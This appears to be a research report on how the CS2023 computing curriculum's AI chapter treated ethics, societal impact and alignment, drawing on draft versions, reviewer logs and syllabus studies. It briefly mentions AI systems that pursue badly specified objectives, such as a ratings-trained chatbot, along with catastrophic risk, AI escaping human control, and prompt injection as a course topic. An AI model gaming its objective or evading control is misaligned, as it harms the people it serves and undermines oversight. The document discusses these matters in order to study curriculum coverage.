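The AI subcommittee decided to create the unit on applications and societal impact, later called AI-SEP, before formal review began. ACM's *AI* (2022), a draft from 27 February 2022, already included the unit and gave it two hours of Tier 2 time. The draft listed ethics, fairness, and trust and explainability as societal issues, and included bias in datasets. Outside experts first reviewed the alpha version, which came out that May.

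The same draft shortened the old elective line to "Philosophical issues". Ethics now had a unit of its own, while philosophy stayed optional.

Three public drafts preceded the final text. The table compares a copy of the alpha draft from July 2022, ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Area* (2022), with later versions of the chapter. The totals leave out most of the hours that AI shares with other areas.

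| Version | AI-SEP hours (CS Core / KA Core) | All AI hours (CS Core / KA Core) | Main additions on ethics and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, 2022 | 1 / 2 | 10 / 10 | Algorithmic and evaluation bias; ethics of machine learning, in the KA Core and electives |
| Beta, March 2023 | 2 / 2 | 11 / 13 | Generative models and how they fail; bias in machine learning, now in the CS Core |
| Gamma, August 2023 | 2 / 2 | 11 / 13 | Privacy and training data; human autonomy and oversight; sustainability; explainable machine learning (Non-core) |
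| Final, January 2024 | 3 / 3 | 12 / 18 | Regulation and legal requirements; unintended consequences; ill-posed problems; ethics of agents; autonomous weapons and human control of robots |

AI-SEP's share of the AI area's CS Core hours rose from 10% in the alpha to 25% in the final version. Its share of the KA Core fell from 20% to 17%, because search and machine learning each grew from three hours to six. The subcommittee therefore did more to raise the minimum AI-SEP coverage for every graduate than to change the balance of topics for students who specialize in AI.

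Some of this growth was for generative models rather than ethics. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the alpha and the beta, and the beta added its new material on generative models to AI-SEP. The unit's required time doubled from one hour to two, but students also had to learn how image generators and large language models work, what they are for and where they fall short. The beta version of *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also added the learning outcome on how generative models fail.

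The gamma draft made the largest change to the list of societal issues, doubling it from three to six. However, the subcommittee didn't update the summary table at the back of that draft, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The table still listed only ethics, fairness, and trust and explainability, so an instructor who checked only the table would have missed human oversight.

### Two kinds of ethics

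The alpha draft listed "Ethics for Machine Learning" without subtopics. It instead had a note that "ML ethics differs substantially from general AI ethics discussions". The note gave the textbook by Stuart Russell and subcommittee member Peter Norvig as the example of a general discussion.

The textbook's 2020 edition, the latest at the time, has a chapter on the philosophy, ethics and safety of AI. The chapter covers bias and privacy, but also autonomous weapons and the danger of giving a machine the wrong objective. ACM doesn't explain which of these subjects the subcommittee considered different from machine learning ethics.

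The beta dropped the note and filled in the subtopics, adding case studies and three kinds of bias to the CS Core, privacy and fairness to the KA Core, and trust and explainability to the electives. Ethics in the machine learning unit was now mostly about data and the people the data describes. General AI ethics remained in the introductory unit, where it was a single word in a list with economic and societal impact.

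This division may help explain why the machine learning unit has no topic on alignment, even though many methods for training a system to pursue the right goal come from machine learning. If the subcommittee thought of wrong objectives as part of general AI ethics, it would have had little reason to put them in that unit. But the note may have had a simpler purpose, such as keeping instructors from assigning the textbook chapter without covering biased data.

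### Cooperation, global problems and a topic that disappeared

According to ACM's *Executive Summary* (2024), most knowledge areas went through at least two cycles of review and revision. The AI subcommittee published a log of comments and its responses for each of the three public drafts.

ACM's *Version Alpha Revision Report* has six entries, three of which are relevant to risk. One reviewer wanted the introductory unit to cover collaboration and cited a paper by Allan Dafoe and colleagues on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work well with each other and with people. For example, two neighboring towns might each use software to keep traffic off their own main street. If each program sends cars through the other town, traffic gets worse in both, even though each program does what its owner wanted.

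The subcommittee declined to add collaboration to the introductory unit because that unit was a broad overview and the subcommittee was saving the topic for other units. The agents unit already had topics on collaborating agents and agent teams. But the other units cover collaboration only as an elective, so a student who takes only the two cores may never study how AI systems cooperate.

A reviewer also asked for a learning outcome on how AI could help with global problems such as poverty and climate change, with a link to the United Nations' development goals. The subcommittee called the goals a fantastic source of problems but thought they belonged in a supplementary document. It said instructors were free to choose their own applications and an existing outcome on solving a real problem was more specific.

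The subcommittee accepted a request to add inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program works out someone's goals from their behavior, and recorded in the log "Inverse RL added to Advanced ML". But neither the beta nor the gamma draft includes the topic in its list of reinforcement learning methods. It appears in the final version of *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, on the same line as learning from demonstration.

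None of the logs contains an explanation for the gap. The beta combined the basic and advanced machine learning units into one, so somebody may have lost the new line while merging the two lists, or the subcommittee may have changed its mind twice. The elective topic closest to alignment was missing from two drafts in a row, and no commenter in the later logs asked about it.

### Why ethics did not get a separate unit

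The most ambitious requests are in ACM's *Version Beta Revision Report*. One reviewer asked for several new units, including one on AI ethics and societal impact and one on human-centered AI (designing systems around the people who use them). The reviewer also wanted every unit to include societal and ethical issues.

The subcommittee replied that existing units covered most of the suggestions. It wanted instructors to teach ethics throughout the area, but listed ethical topics in a unit only when they were specific to that unit, such as data privacy. Instructors would rely on AI-SEP for other ethical topics.

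A second, more direct request was to reduce the number of search units and add units on ethical AI. The subcommittee answered that it needed the search hours to cover the listed topics and that ethics was part of AI-SEP. Between the gamma and final versions, AI-SEP gained an hour in each core, and search gained two hours in the KA Core to make room for constraint satisfaction, a method for problems such as scheduling classes without conflicts.

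Another comment included a plan for a whole degree in AI. Six of its 18 core units were divided equally among applications and societal impact, the ethical implications of AI, and human-centered AI. The subcommittee said that most of the proposed units were already part of others, that the plan didn't follow the CS2023 format, and that ethics belonged with applications.

A separate unit would have had its own hours, which instructors could not have spent on other topics such as data cleaning. The subcommittee's arrangement also has an advantage, because students can see how a technical choice affects people in a particular case. But it leaves more to the instructor, as two other responses in the log show.

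One reviewer wanted AI-SEP to list the main ethical and human-centered issues for each field, such as medicine or social media. The subcommittee preferred to give instructors as much flexibility as possible and made them responsible for finding the issues in whichever application they chose. An instructor who picks software that grades school essays, for example, has to realize for herself that it might mark down students writing in their second language, or reward long words over good arguments.

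The other response concerned the introductory unit, where a reviewer wanted a learning outcome for each topic, including the ethical and philosophical ones. The subcommittee declined because an outcome could combine several topics. Outcomes can generally do this, but the unit's outcomes at the time covered the Turing test, human-like reasoning and the characteristics of problems, and none clearly combined ethics with another topic.

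### Ten comments on ethics

The last log covers comments from October 2023, after AAAI and its education community had emailed their members about the draft. Ten of its 14 entries are about ethics. The subcommittee accepted six of these requests at least in part:

| Request | Subcommittee's response |
|---|---|
| Put more emphasis on ethics | Accepted: AI-SEP went from two hours to three in each core |
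| Add an ethics outcome to machine learning | Accepted: none of the existing outcomes mentioned ethics |
| Add ethics to the agents unit | Accepted as a good point |
| Add ethics to an agents learning outcome | Accepted |
| Add ethics to the robotics unit | Accepted, under a new heading on applications |
| Add privacy, intellectual property and "oversimplification" to machine learning | Partly accepted: added intellectual property, and explainability as its best guess at what "oversimplification" meant |
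| Give ethical behavior its own line in the introduction | Declined: the unit had only one KA Core hour, and other units would cover ethics in depth |
| Add ethical issues to an introductory outcome | Declined: they depend on the application |
| List ethics under working with data | Declined: the unit already covered it elsewhere |
| Make ethics relevant to two more AI-SEP outcomes | Declined: ethics should inform students' answers anyway |

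The subcommittee tended to accept requests to add a line and decline requests to move ethics to a more prominent place. Its reasons for declining were about organization, and it never argued that a topic was unimportant. In response to the comment about the introduction, it wrote that ethics was "definitely not a minor issue".

ACM lists the extra hour for AI-SEP, which looks like the biggest concession, as the response to two different comments. One asked for more emphasis on ethics, and the other asked for more on how generative models work, including attention and large general-purpose models. An even split of the hour would give ethics 30 more minutes in each core.

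Ethics may have fared better than that in the CS Core. The gamma draft required every student to learn how generative models work, but the final version moves that explanation to AI-SEP's KA Core and keeps only the models' uses and pitfalls in its CS Core. The machine learning unit still includes a basic introduction for everyone. The move should have freed some required time, though part of it would have gone to new items such as how to deal with ill-posed problems.

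The request about robots had an unusually large effect. The reviewer said that robotics raises "HUGE ethical issues" and suggested adding a line called "Ethical issues". The subcommittee responded with five lines, including one on human oversight and control and one on autonomous weapons, which the logged comment hadn't mentioned. The latter is the AI chapter's only explicit mention of weapons. The subcommittee also added a learning outcome on the ethical issues of a real robot.

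### Changes that nobody seems to have requested

Several of the entries most relevant to AI risk don't match any comment in the logs. The most important, human autonomy and oversight, first appeared in the gamma draft. Reviewers of the beta draft had asked for human-centered AI, a related idea, but the subcommittee didn't connect the two in its responses. The logs also contain no request for unintended consequences, ill-posed problems, or the word "security" in the introductory unit.

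The simplest explanation is that the subcommittee thought of these changes itself. According to each log, its members made other edits independently and accepted minor suggestions without recording them. Comments sent through an online form or by email could also have prompted changes, as could the task force's summer 2023 survey of educators about the CS Core topics.

There may also have been an intermediate draft. One of the October comments quotes the fourth learning outcome in the introductory unit, beginning with "Enumerate". The gamma has only three outcomes there, and the matching one begins with "Determine". The final version has four, including the one quoted in the comment, with the same wording. The October reviewers therefore probably read a newer draft than the gamma, which the task force posted in August, and that draft may already have included some of the changes in the table's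 last row.

Anyone assigning credit can use the logs to trace the ethics outcome in machine learning to a reviewer's request. But the logs don't show who first suggested human oversight, or whether the subcommittee debated it at length or added it quickly.

### Nobody asked for alignment

None of the 37 entries in the three logs asks for a topic on alignment, robustness or catastrophic risk.

The request closest to robustness came in October from a professor who had also worked in AI in industry for five years and thought the draft looked 20 years old. The reviewer listed MLOps, the work of running machine learning systems after release, among the critical subjects that were missing. MLOps usually includes checking whether a model's accuracy is falling, so adding it could have introduced the problem of data that change over time. The subcommittee replied that the cores were minimal and that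 students who wanted an AI career would take more courses. The final chapter doesn't include MLOps, even as an elective.

The request closest to alignment was for inverse reinforcement learning, but the log does not include a reason for it. The reviewer may have been thinking about human values or about teaching robots physical tasks.

The lack of requests is some evidence that these subjects weren't a priority for the reviewers. The logs are meant to cover only the most major comments, but the subcommittee included some small ones. In the beta log, for example, someone found the phrase "no free lunch" too informal, and the subcommittee explained that it was the name of a theorem. The subcommittee recorded even that comment, so it would probably have recorded a request for a topic on human extinction.

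It is much weaker evidence of what computer science educators in general wanted, because very few of them formally reviewed the AI drafts. ACM's *Principles and Processes* (2024) lists one invited reviewer and no completed reviews for the alpha. For the beta, the task force invited ten people and received two reviews, while the area on basic software development received eight. These figures exclude informal feedback, which may be the source of the comments in the alpha log.

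A common opinion can easily be absent from two reviews. If one in five AI instructors would have asked for a topic on alignment, the chance that neither of two randomly chosen reviewers would ask for it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Even if half of all instructors would have asked for it, the chance would still be 25%.

The reviewers weren't a random sample either, because each committee suggested experts to review its own area, and for the beta, qualified educators could also nominate themselves. Committees often know people who share their interests, so the AI subcommittee's reviewers may have overlooked the same issues it did. The October emails reached a much wider group, but the log doesn't record how many people replied.

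The surveys of core topics couldn't fill this gap because their questions were about topics already in the CS Core. An instructor's answer that A* search was unnecessary, for example, wouldn't show whether that instructor wanted a lesson on alignment.

A reviewer who asked for a unit on catastrophic risk would probably have received the same answer as those who wanted one on ethics. A request for a single Non-core line would have had a better chance, since the line would need no classroom hours and no new unit. The subcommittee added human-robot interaction on request, replying only "Done", and also added inverse reinforcement learning and the ethics of agents when asked.

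## AAAI's part and the authors' reasons

ACM and IEEE-CS invited AAAI to help revise the guidelines in 2020. According to Eaton and Epstein, the two societies recognized that people who build AI systems must understand the systems' potential and impact. ACM's *World's Leading Technology Associations Publish Comprehensive Curricular Guidelines for Computer Science* (2024) adds that AI had become more important as a discipline and was disrupting the teaching of computer science. None of these reasons is specifically about preventing harm, though "impact" could include harm.

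### Two seats out of seventeen

AAAI nominated two of the steering committee's 17 members: Eric Eaton of the University of Pennsylvania and Susan Epstein of the City University of New York. Kumar and colleagues list eight for ACM and seven for IEEE-CS, so the others could easily have outvoted AAAI's two members on the guidelines as a whole. AAAI's members had much more influence over the AI chapter, because Eaton led the subcommittee that wrote it.

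His subcommittee had eight members, including himself and Epstein. Amruth Kumar, who co-chaired the task force for ACM, was also a member, so the chapter wasn't AAAI's work alone. Three members worked outside universities, at Google, GE Research and the US Naval Research Laboratory. All eight worked in the United States, although the full task force had members from 17 countries.

Peter Norvig, the member from Google, wrote a textbook with Stuart Russell that discusses the danger of giving a machine the wrong objective, so at least one person on the subcommittee knew about alignment. But the membership list doesn't show whether Norvig suggested the topic or thought undergraduates should have to study it.

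Most AAAI members had a chance to comment much later than ACM's special interest groups, which heard about the first draft in May 2022. In ACM's logs, the first emails to the general membership of AAAI and of EAAI, AAAI's symposium on AI education, appear in October 2023. By then the task force had published three drafts and was three months from finishing. Members could still ask for another line or another hour, but it was late to propose a new unit.

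### A small core and 95 electives

In their 2024 paper, Eaton and Epstein give four main reasons for the shape of the AI chapter. They never mention alignment, so their paper can't establish why it is missing from the chapter, but readers can check which of the four reasons could explain its absence.

One reason is that small departments needed a small core, while large departments and industry wanted a bigger one. Eaton and Epstein admit that the result is "one-size-fits-none".

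The CS Core's limited size is a good explanation for why it has no hour on alignment, but a weaker one for why it doesn't mention alignment at all. If a class spends an hour on the six societal issues in AI-SEP, adding a seventh would cut the time for each from ten minutes to about eight and a half. The size of the KA Core was also less fixed than this explanation suggests, since the subcommittee added three hours to it in response to comments on the August 2023 draft.

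For the electives, size explains nothing. A count of the numbered topics in the AI chapter shows how many of them use no core hours:

| Level | Numbered topics | Core hours, including shared hours |
|---|---|---|
| CS Core | 25 | 16 |
| KA Core | 23 | 18 |
| Non-core | 95 | None |

About two-thirds of the 95 topics are Non-core, including rule-based expert systems and tabu search, a method that avoids repeating its recent moves. Departments don't have to teach Non-core topics, so adding another would not have taken time from required teaching.

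ACM's log of comments on the alpha draft shows that the subcommittee sometimes refused electives for other reasons. It turned down a planning method because existing topics already covered it. It also turned down digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep matched to a real object such as a jet engine, because it considered them an application rather than an AI technique.

The subcommittee could have used the first argument against alignment by pointing to "unintended consequences". The second argument would have been weaker, because training a model from human feedback is a technique.

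### A text meant to last ten years

Eaton and Epstein also wanted the chapter to stay current for ten years, so they concentrated on essential techniques and ideas and left instructors to choose current applications. Even in the 18 months between the first draft and the final version, large language models became so widely used that the subcommittee had to add them.

This is a sensible reason to leave out particular alignment methods, which may soon be out of date, but not the underlying problem, because people will probably still be giving machines badly chosen objectives in ten years. AAAI had already shown concern about the distant future when it held a presidential panel on long-term AI futures in 2008 and 2009.

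The subcommittee was also willing to include details that would date quickly. It named Bard as an example of a language model, and Google renamed Bard about three weeks after ACM endorsed the guidelines. The label "as of 2023" kept the example accurate, and a similar label would have done the same for alignment methods.

The text may not have to last ten years. In ACM's announcement, Kumar called CS2023 a "living document" that the societies would update regularly. If they do, they can replace an outdated entry before the next edition.

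### Disagreement that led to additions

Eaton and Epstein report that people disagreed widely about what an AI curriculum should contain. Even the volunteers who wrote the chapter disagreed about the two cores, and the disagreement grew as outsiders commented on the drafts.

There is no sign that alignment was left out because one group proposed it and another objected. The complaints that Eaton and Epstein quote are about classical methods, deep learning and ethics, and the logs contain no request to include alignment.

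When people disagreed, the subcommittee often added material, as it did for supporters of constraint satisfaction. A dispute over alignment might also have led to an addition, perhaps a single elective line.

### Studying ethics through applications

The remaining reason comes closest to explaining the omission. Eaton and Epstein didn't want a separate unit on ethics because instructors might cover the subject in only one class session. They also argue that the same technique raises different issues in different settings. For example, a language model that writes dialogue for a video game can do less damage than one that summarizes legal texts for a trial defense.

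Students can learn about alignment from a hypothetical bakery that uses software to decide how many loaves to bake. The programmers reward the software for having few loaves left over at closing time, so it learns to choose a number so low that the shelves are empty by noon. A class could discuss what the owner wanted, what the programmers measured and how the two differed.

But the students might conclude only that the bakery needs a better target. They would have to compare applications to see that a chatbot trained on people's ratings can go wrong for the same reason, and the CS Core requires only one application. Catastrophic risk is even harder to cover this way, because instructors choose from existing applications and nobody has yet built one that permanently escaped human control.

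The subcommittee's rule, recorded in ACM's log for the beta draft, allowed an exception for ethical issues specific to a unit, which that unit could list. A badly chosen objective is at least as specific to machine learning as data privacy is, and "objective function" is already a KA Core item in the machine learning unit. The subcommittee could have added a line there about badly chosen objectives without changing its approach.

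So this reason can explain how a careful group might overlook alignment, but not why the group would have had to exclude it.

### Checking the authors' account

Eaton and Epstein are the best sources on what the subcommittee was trying to do and the limits it felt. But they are assessing their own work, in a paper for AAAI's education symposium. Two of the public accounts by participants are a little more flattering than the documents support.

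The first is the paper's description of the October 2023 consultation. Eaton and Epstein quote three complaints and match each with an improvement. One complaint was that the draft looked archaic, and they write that it led to more hours and depth on deep learning and generative models. But in ACM's log, the space for changes made in response to that comment is blank, and the subcommittee defends the draft. The log lists the extra material on generative models as a response to a different comment.

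Eaton and Epstein also list time for generative models and time for ethics as separate improvements, although AI-SEP gained only one hour in each core to cover both. They may have been condensing a long log into a few lines, but a reader of the paper alone would probably think ethics had gained more time than it did.

The second is Eaton's summary of CS2023 on his University of Pennsylvania web page, *AI Education*. He writes that the revised AI recommendations integrate responsible AI throughout courses, and gives ethics, safety, trust, explainability and impact as examples. The AI chapter never uses the word "safety", though it covers the other four by name.

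Eaton may regard safety as part of ethics or human oversight, in which case he would see no gap to explain. That would fit the rest of the evidence well, but he doesn't say what he means by "safety".

### What AAAI's arrival changed

AAAI's representatives worked on several changes to the AI area: a new name, a required core, material on generative models, and late additions on ethics. Some of these changes would probably have happened without AAAI.

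The change of name from "Intelligent Systems" to "Artificial Intelligence" is the weakest evidence of AAAI's influence. Eaton and Epstein explain that the new name is the more common term. Kumar and colleagues list nine knowledge areas that the task force renamed, so the change was not particular to AI.

The 2022 alpha draft already had ten CS Core hours for AI months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't explain most of the increase in required AI hours. AAAI's influence could explain it, but so could growing demand for AI skills. The task force's new system of levels also contributed. Architecture and Organization, the area on computer hardware, likewise went from no hours in the strictest tier of CS2013 to nine in the CS Core.

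The core as a whole shrank, but AI was one of only six areas whose CS Core hours exceeded both of their old tiers combined. The others included algorithms, mathematics, and society and ethics. AAAI's two representatives led only two areas between them, so other people led at least four of the six that grew.

The material on generative models appeared after ChatGPT's release, and the task force also gave the subject its own chapter. The task force would probably have added something on generative models to the AI chapter without AAAI's help.

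AAAI's clearest contribution may have been its mailing lists. The October emails prompted comments that led to more time for AI-SEP and new entries on the ethics of agents and robots. ACM and IEEE-CS might not have reached the commenters on their own, but some commenters may also have belonged to ACM's special interest group on AI, which had been hearing about the drafts since May 2022.

The task force tried to put a unit on society and ethics in every knowledge area, so AI would almost certainly have had one, AI-SEP, without AAAI. Unlike most of these units, AI-SEP has its own core hours, but no available document shows who argued for them.

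### What AAAI's leaders have said about risk

In April 2023, while the subcommittee was revising the beta draft, 19 people who had led AAAI or were about to lead it signed an open letter on managing progress in AI. They named five concerns, and the final AI chapter covers most of them:

| Concern in the letter | Closest entry in the AI chapter | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Shortcomings and pitfalls of generative models | CS Core |
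| Biased recommendations | Bias in data, algorithms and evaluation | CS Core |
| Threats to privacy | Privacy and the use of training data | CS Core |
| New tools for "bad actors" | The word "security" in a topic on AI's impact | KA Core |
| Effects on jobs | Economic impact of AI | CS Core |

The signatories also urged AAAI and its members to do more work on "AI safety and reliability" and to study short-term and longer-term effects on society. They didn't mention extinction, loss of control or alignment. They signed as individuals, so the letter was not an official AAAI position. It was about research and policy more than teaching.

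Some former presidents went further. Bart Selman, who led AAAI from 2020 to 2022, signed both that letter and the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. Stuart Russell, Norvig's co-author, also signed the call for a pause. People close to AAAI were arguing publicly about serious risks while the subcommittee was still working.

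AAAI's conference also brought safety researchers and educators together. researchr's *AAAI 2023*, a list of conference proceedings, includes a two-day workshop on AI safety in Washington in February 2023. AAAI's education symposium took place there the same week. The subcommittee could easily have found a safety expert, though none of this shows that the two groups discussed CS2023.

AAAI gave safety a more prominent place after CS2023 came out. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes a panel of 24 researchers, chaired by outgoing AAAI president Francesca Rossi, that surveyed 475 others. The panel's report, published by AAAI (2025), has 17 chapters, including "AI Ethics & Safety" and one on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Panel members began a series of video discussions that December with the topic of general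 intelligence, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

The panel began work in the summer of 2024, too late to influence the curriculum. Its chapters are also about research, and a subject can be important to researchers without belonging in a required undergraduate course. Still, if the panel's list had existed in 2021, the subcommittee might have found it harder to leave the word "safety" out of its chapter.

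### Newer work on AI curricula

AAAI and ACM have also supported AI education work outside CS2023, including LEVEL UP AI, which the US National Science Foundation funds and the Computing Research Association (CRA) helps run. CRA (2024) names AAAI, ACM and IEEE-CS as key collaborators, and CRA's *NSF LEVEL UP AI* lists Eaton as AAAI's representative on the advisory board. Two other board members, Nate Derbinsky and Ashok Goel, contributed to the CS2023 AI chapter.

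The CRA's *Designing AI Curriculum Pathways* came out in July 2026, after workshops with 29 participants from 29 institutions. It recommends eight foundational areas for students who specialize in AI. One is "Human Centered AI and Ethics", which covers human-computer interaction, fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. CS2023 reviewers had asked for units much like this one, but the subcommittee had declined to add them.

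The recommendations list agents among the foundations, but security and privacy in AI systems only as supplementary topics. They don't mention alignment or safety, even though they set no limit on classroom hours. This suggests that a small core isn't the only reason AI curricula leave out alignment. However, the list is about a page long, so it omits many important subjects, and the participants met before the July 2026 break-in.

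The accreditor CSAB also included draft criteria for degrees with AI or machine learning in their titles in its *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2025). "Ethics and responsible AI" was a required topic, which became "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" in the next version (2026). CSAB also added MLOps, which the CS2023 subcommittee had left out despite a reviewer's request.

A smaller proposal in the 2026 document would add "the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the techniques, skills and tools that every accredited bachelor's program in computing must teach, including ordinary computer science degrees. Both proposals were due for a vote on 6 November 2026. If approved, the AI degree criteria would take effect in fall 2027, while the proposal for all computing degrees would first go out for a year of public comment. Because the new phrase is in a list of tools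 and skills, a department could probably meet the requirement by teaching students to check code that a chatbot wrote.

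## Syllabus studies, surveys and classroom trials

No published study appears to have measured how many of CS2023's AI hours departments teach, or whether their graduates get the three CS Core hours of AI-SEP. Researchers have counted courses, read syllabuses and surveyed instructors, and a few have questioned students before and after lessons on ethics. Their work gives a rough idea of how much time AI ethics gets but contains little about robustness or interpretability and even less about alignment.

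Teaching hours would be hard to measure because CS2023 lets departments spread a subject over several courses. A student might discuss biased data in a database course, privacy in a web design course and chatbots in a first programming class. A researcher would have to check all of a department's required courses and add up the minutes spent on the subject, which most syllabuses don't list.

The task force surveyed 427 academics and 865 people in industry at the start of the project in 2021, according to Communications of the ACM. It used their answers to help write the guidelines, so the responses can't show what departments did with the guidelines afterward.

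### Matching course names

In *Comparative Analysis Vision of Worldwide AI Courses*, Xia, Li and Li (2024) compared university courses with CS2023. They collected the names of courses in AI programs, sorted them into eight groups by shared words, and made a word cloud of the required ones. Of 29 universities, 16 offered machine learning, eight offered natural language processing and eight offered computer vision. They concluded that AI teaching is in line with CS2023.

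Course names are too little evidence for that conclusion. This method would treat two universities' "Machine Learning" courses as identical even if one included two hours on bias and the other included none. AI-SEP would be especially hard to find this way, because the AI subcommittee wants instructors to teach it inside courses with other names.

Muzny and colleagues make a similar criticism and have better data on requirements, though only for AI degrees. They searched 569 American universities, which together produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates, and found that 320 had no AI program. Students at those universities may still take an AI course as part of a computer science degree, but the researchers left individual courses for later work.

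Their figures show that AI majors rarely substitute an ethics course for technical teaching. Of the 66 majors they analyzed, 25 require a course on AI ethics, and 24 of those also require a general AI course. It is unknown what the general courses teach about ethics.

### AI ethics in 4,350 syllabuses

Two recent studies examined syllabuses, not just course names. Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025), in *AI Ethics Education in India*, looked for syllabuses from India's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions and analyzed those they found, as they stood in June 2025. Aljedaani and Parthasarathy (2026), in *How AI Ethics is Taught*, did similar work on top American universities.

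| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Syllabuses | 3,395 in computing and related fields | 955 on AI |
| With AI ethics | 75 (2.2%) | 83 (8.7%) |
| Time on AI ethics | One session in 60% of the 75, two sessions in 20% | One or two sessions in most of the 83 |

These samples don't show that American universities teach four times as much AI ethics as Indian ones, because the Indian sample includes courses on all kinds of computing, while the American one includes only courses related to AI. If a department has 50 courses, and the only ones that cover ethics are its two AI courses, ethics appears in 4% of all its courses but in 100% of its AI courses.

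A small share of courses can also reach a larger share of students, since a department can require all its students to take one course. The 75 Indian courses came from 22 universities, so at least 22 of the top 100 taught some AI ethics.

Mittal and colleagues did their coding by hand. If a course didn't mention AI ethics in its title or description, two researchers searched its learning outcomes for related themes, such as fairness, privacy, safety and effects on society. They checked each other's work but published no figure for how often they had agreed. They then sorted the 75 courses by topic, and a course could count under several:

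| Theme | Share of the 75 courses |
|---|---|
| Privacy, law and the handling of data | 42% |
| Who is responsible for AI, and policy | 32% |
| Moral philosophy and ethical dilemmas | 24% |
| How people and AI systems work together | 24% |
| Bias and fairness | 18% |
| Safety and robustness | 16% |
| Problems specific to generative AI | 11% |
| Justice and effects on society | 8% |

The 16% for safety and robustness amounts to 12 courses out of 3,395. Their topics included adversarial robustness and safe reinforcement learning. Eight courses covered concerns about generative AI, such as misinformation, prompt injection and "value misalignment", the listed topic closest to alignment. The list has no row for interpretability, although using explainability techniques was among the eight most common kinds of learning outcome.

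The figure for robustness is probably too low, because the researchers were looking for ethics and may have left out courses that taught adversarial examples purely as engineering. More surprisingly, fewer than one in five of these courses listed bias, which CS2023 requires students to learn about in both the machine learning unit and AI-SEP.

If a session lasts about an hour, 80% of the 75 courses spent two hours or less on AI ethics, compared with three hours for AI-SEP. A student could still reach three hours by taking several of these courses, but might never have to show what they learned, since none of the 75 syllabuses described an assessment specifically on AI ethics. More than 90% also listed no reading specifically about it.

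A syllabus may not match what is taught. An instructor who spends ten minutes on a news story about a chatbot won't have listed it in advance, and one who planned an ethics session for the last week may cancel it because an earlier topic ran over. The sample may also be unrepresentative. Fewer than half of the 100 Indian institutions had detailed course information on their websites, and Mittal and colleagues think their sample overrepresents instructors who are comfortable making their materials public.

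Some researchers have tried to save time by having a language model read the syllabuses. In *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025), the model made mistakes in simple counts and reported more syllabuses than the collection contained, so the researchers checked its numbers by hand. About a third of the web links that Muzny and colleagues' automatic tools first found were also wrong. Even accurate software would leave a problem because, according to *Automatic Classification of Pedagogical Materials against CS Curriculum Guidelines* (2026), it is difficult to draw reliable conclusions about a course from its syllabus alone.

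*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) cites an older study by Saltz and colleagues in which 12% of technical machine learning courses had any ethics content. That study and the one behind the newer American figure of 8.7% looked at different kinds of courses, so the lower figure doesn't mean that coverage has fallen.

### Why 33% and 55% can both be right

Estimates of how many computer science degrees require ethics also differ. *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* (2025), a review of 250 bachelor's programs around the world, found that 33% require it and that almost half of the universities offer no computing ethics course. Barkhuff and Zegura found that 55% of 100 sampled American programs require it.

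Dougherty explains that the 33% covers only separate ethics courses, while the 55% also includes ethics taught within other courses. A department that teaches ethics only within technical courses could therefore count as having no requirement in the first study but as having one in the second.

One sample was worldwide and the other American, so the 22-point difference between the figures could partly reflect geography. It doesn't establish that 22% of programs teach ethics only within technical courses. Neither figure is specifically about AI, and a program that requires ethics may require anything from part of a course to a full one.

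Surveys suggest that more instructors support teaching ethics than teach it. Aljedaani, Parthasarathy and Aljohani (2026) surveyed 91 American instructors for *Who Teaches AI Ethics?* and found that most were strongly inclined to include AI ethics but faced persistent barriers. An earlier survey of 138 instructors, *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses* (2023), asked about barriers to teaching computing ethics in general. Instructors who care about ethics may be more likely to answer such surveys, and those who want to teach it may never find the time.

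Barkhuff surveyed people who run graduate studies at 81 American computing programs, according to Georgia Tech. Of these, 72% thought that master's students should have to study ethics, but only 46% said their institution required an ethics course. Barriers included having to drop a technical course to make room for ethics and a belief among faculty that students had already covered enough ethics as undergraduates. That belief is often wrong if, as both estimates suggest, a third or more of undergraduate programs have no ethics requirement.

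### Courses that teach AI safety by name

Some universities do teach AI safety explicitly. One is the University of Michigan, which offers a course called Ethics for AI and Robotics. Kuipers (2026), in *Reading Assignments for CSE/ROB 543*, divides its 27 lectures as follows:

| Part of the course | Lectures |
|---|---|
| Introduction | 1 |
| Foundations of ethics and cooperation | 4 |
| Safety and autonomous vehicles | 4 |
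| Surveillance and privacy | 5 |
| Bias and fairness | 4 |
| Jobs, automation and inequality | 5 |
| Regulation, alignment and a final synthesis | 4 |

One lecture in the part on vehicles is called "AI Safety and Existential Threats". Beforehand, students read an essay by Vernor Vinge on the technological singularity, the idea that machines smarter than people could soon change the world beyond recognition. They also read an article by Stuart Russell on why it isn't too early to worry. Another lecture, near the end of the course, covers whether AI can be aligned with human values. One of its readings compares alignment to writing a contract. An employer can't list everything a new babysitter should and shouldn't do, and a robot's designers can't specify all of this in its reward either.

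The University of Michigan (2026) scheduled the lecture on existential threats for 9 February and gave each lecture a 90-minute slot. The two lectures on safety and alignment take about three hours, as much time as CS2023 sets aside for all of AI-SEP in the CS Core. They make up 7% of the course, and Kuipers spends more than twice as long on surveillance.

Other universities teach more technical courses. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *CSCI 6962/4180 Trustworthy Machine Learning, Fall 2025* (2025) covers alignment, fairness, robustness, privacy and ways to attack a model. It lists outcomes that would fill several gaps in the AI chapter. Students analyze how noise and deliberate attacks affect a model, and learn the mathematics of adversarial robustness.

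Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), an advanced seminar on safety and alignment, covers whether current safeguards are good enough and how to improve them. Stanford University's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* is about AI much smarter than people. It begins with questions a skeptic would ask, such as why the operator of a misbehaving AI wouldn't just modify it or shut it down.

Such courses are recent. The instructor who wrote *About This Course* (2024) believed that it was only the fifth regular course on alignment at a major university, and that three of the other four had started within the previous six months. Nobody seems to have counted them since. A handful of well-known examples says little about ordinary departments, and these courses mostly suit students who already know some machine learning. (Michigan's has been more accessible, as the University of Michigan (2022)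 ran a version for undergraduates.)

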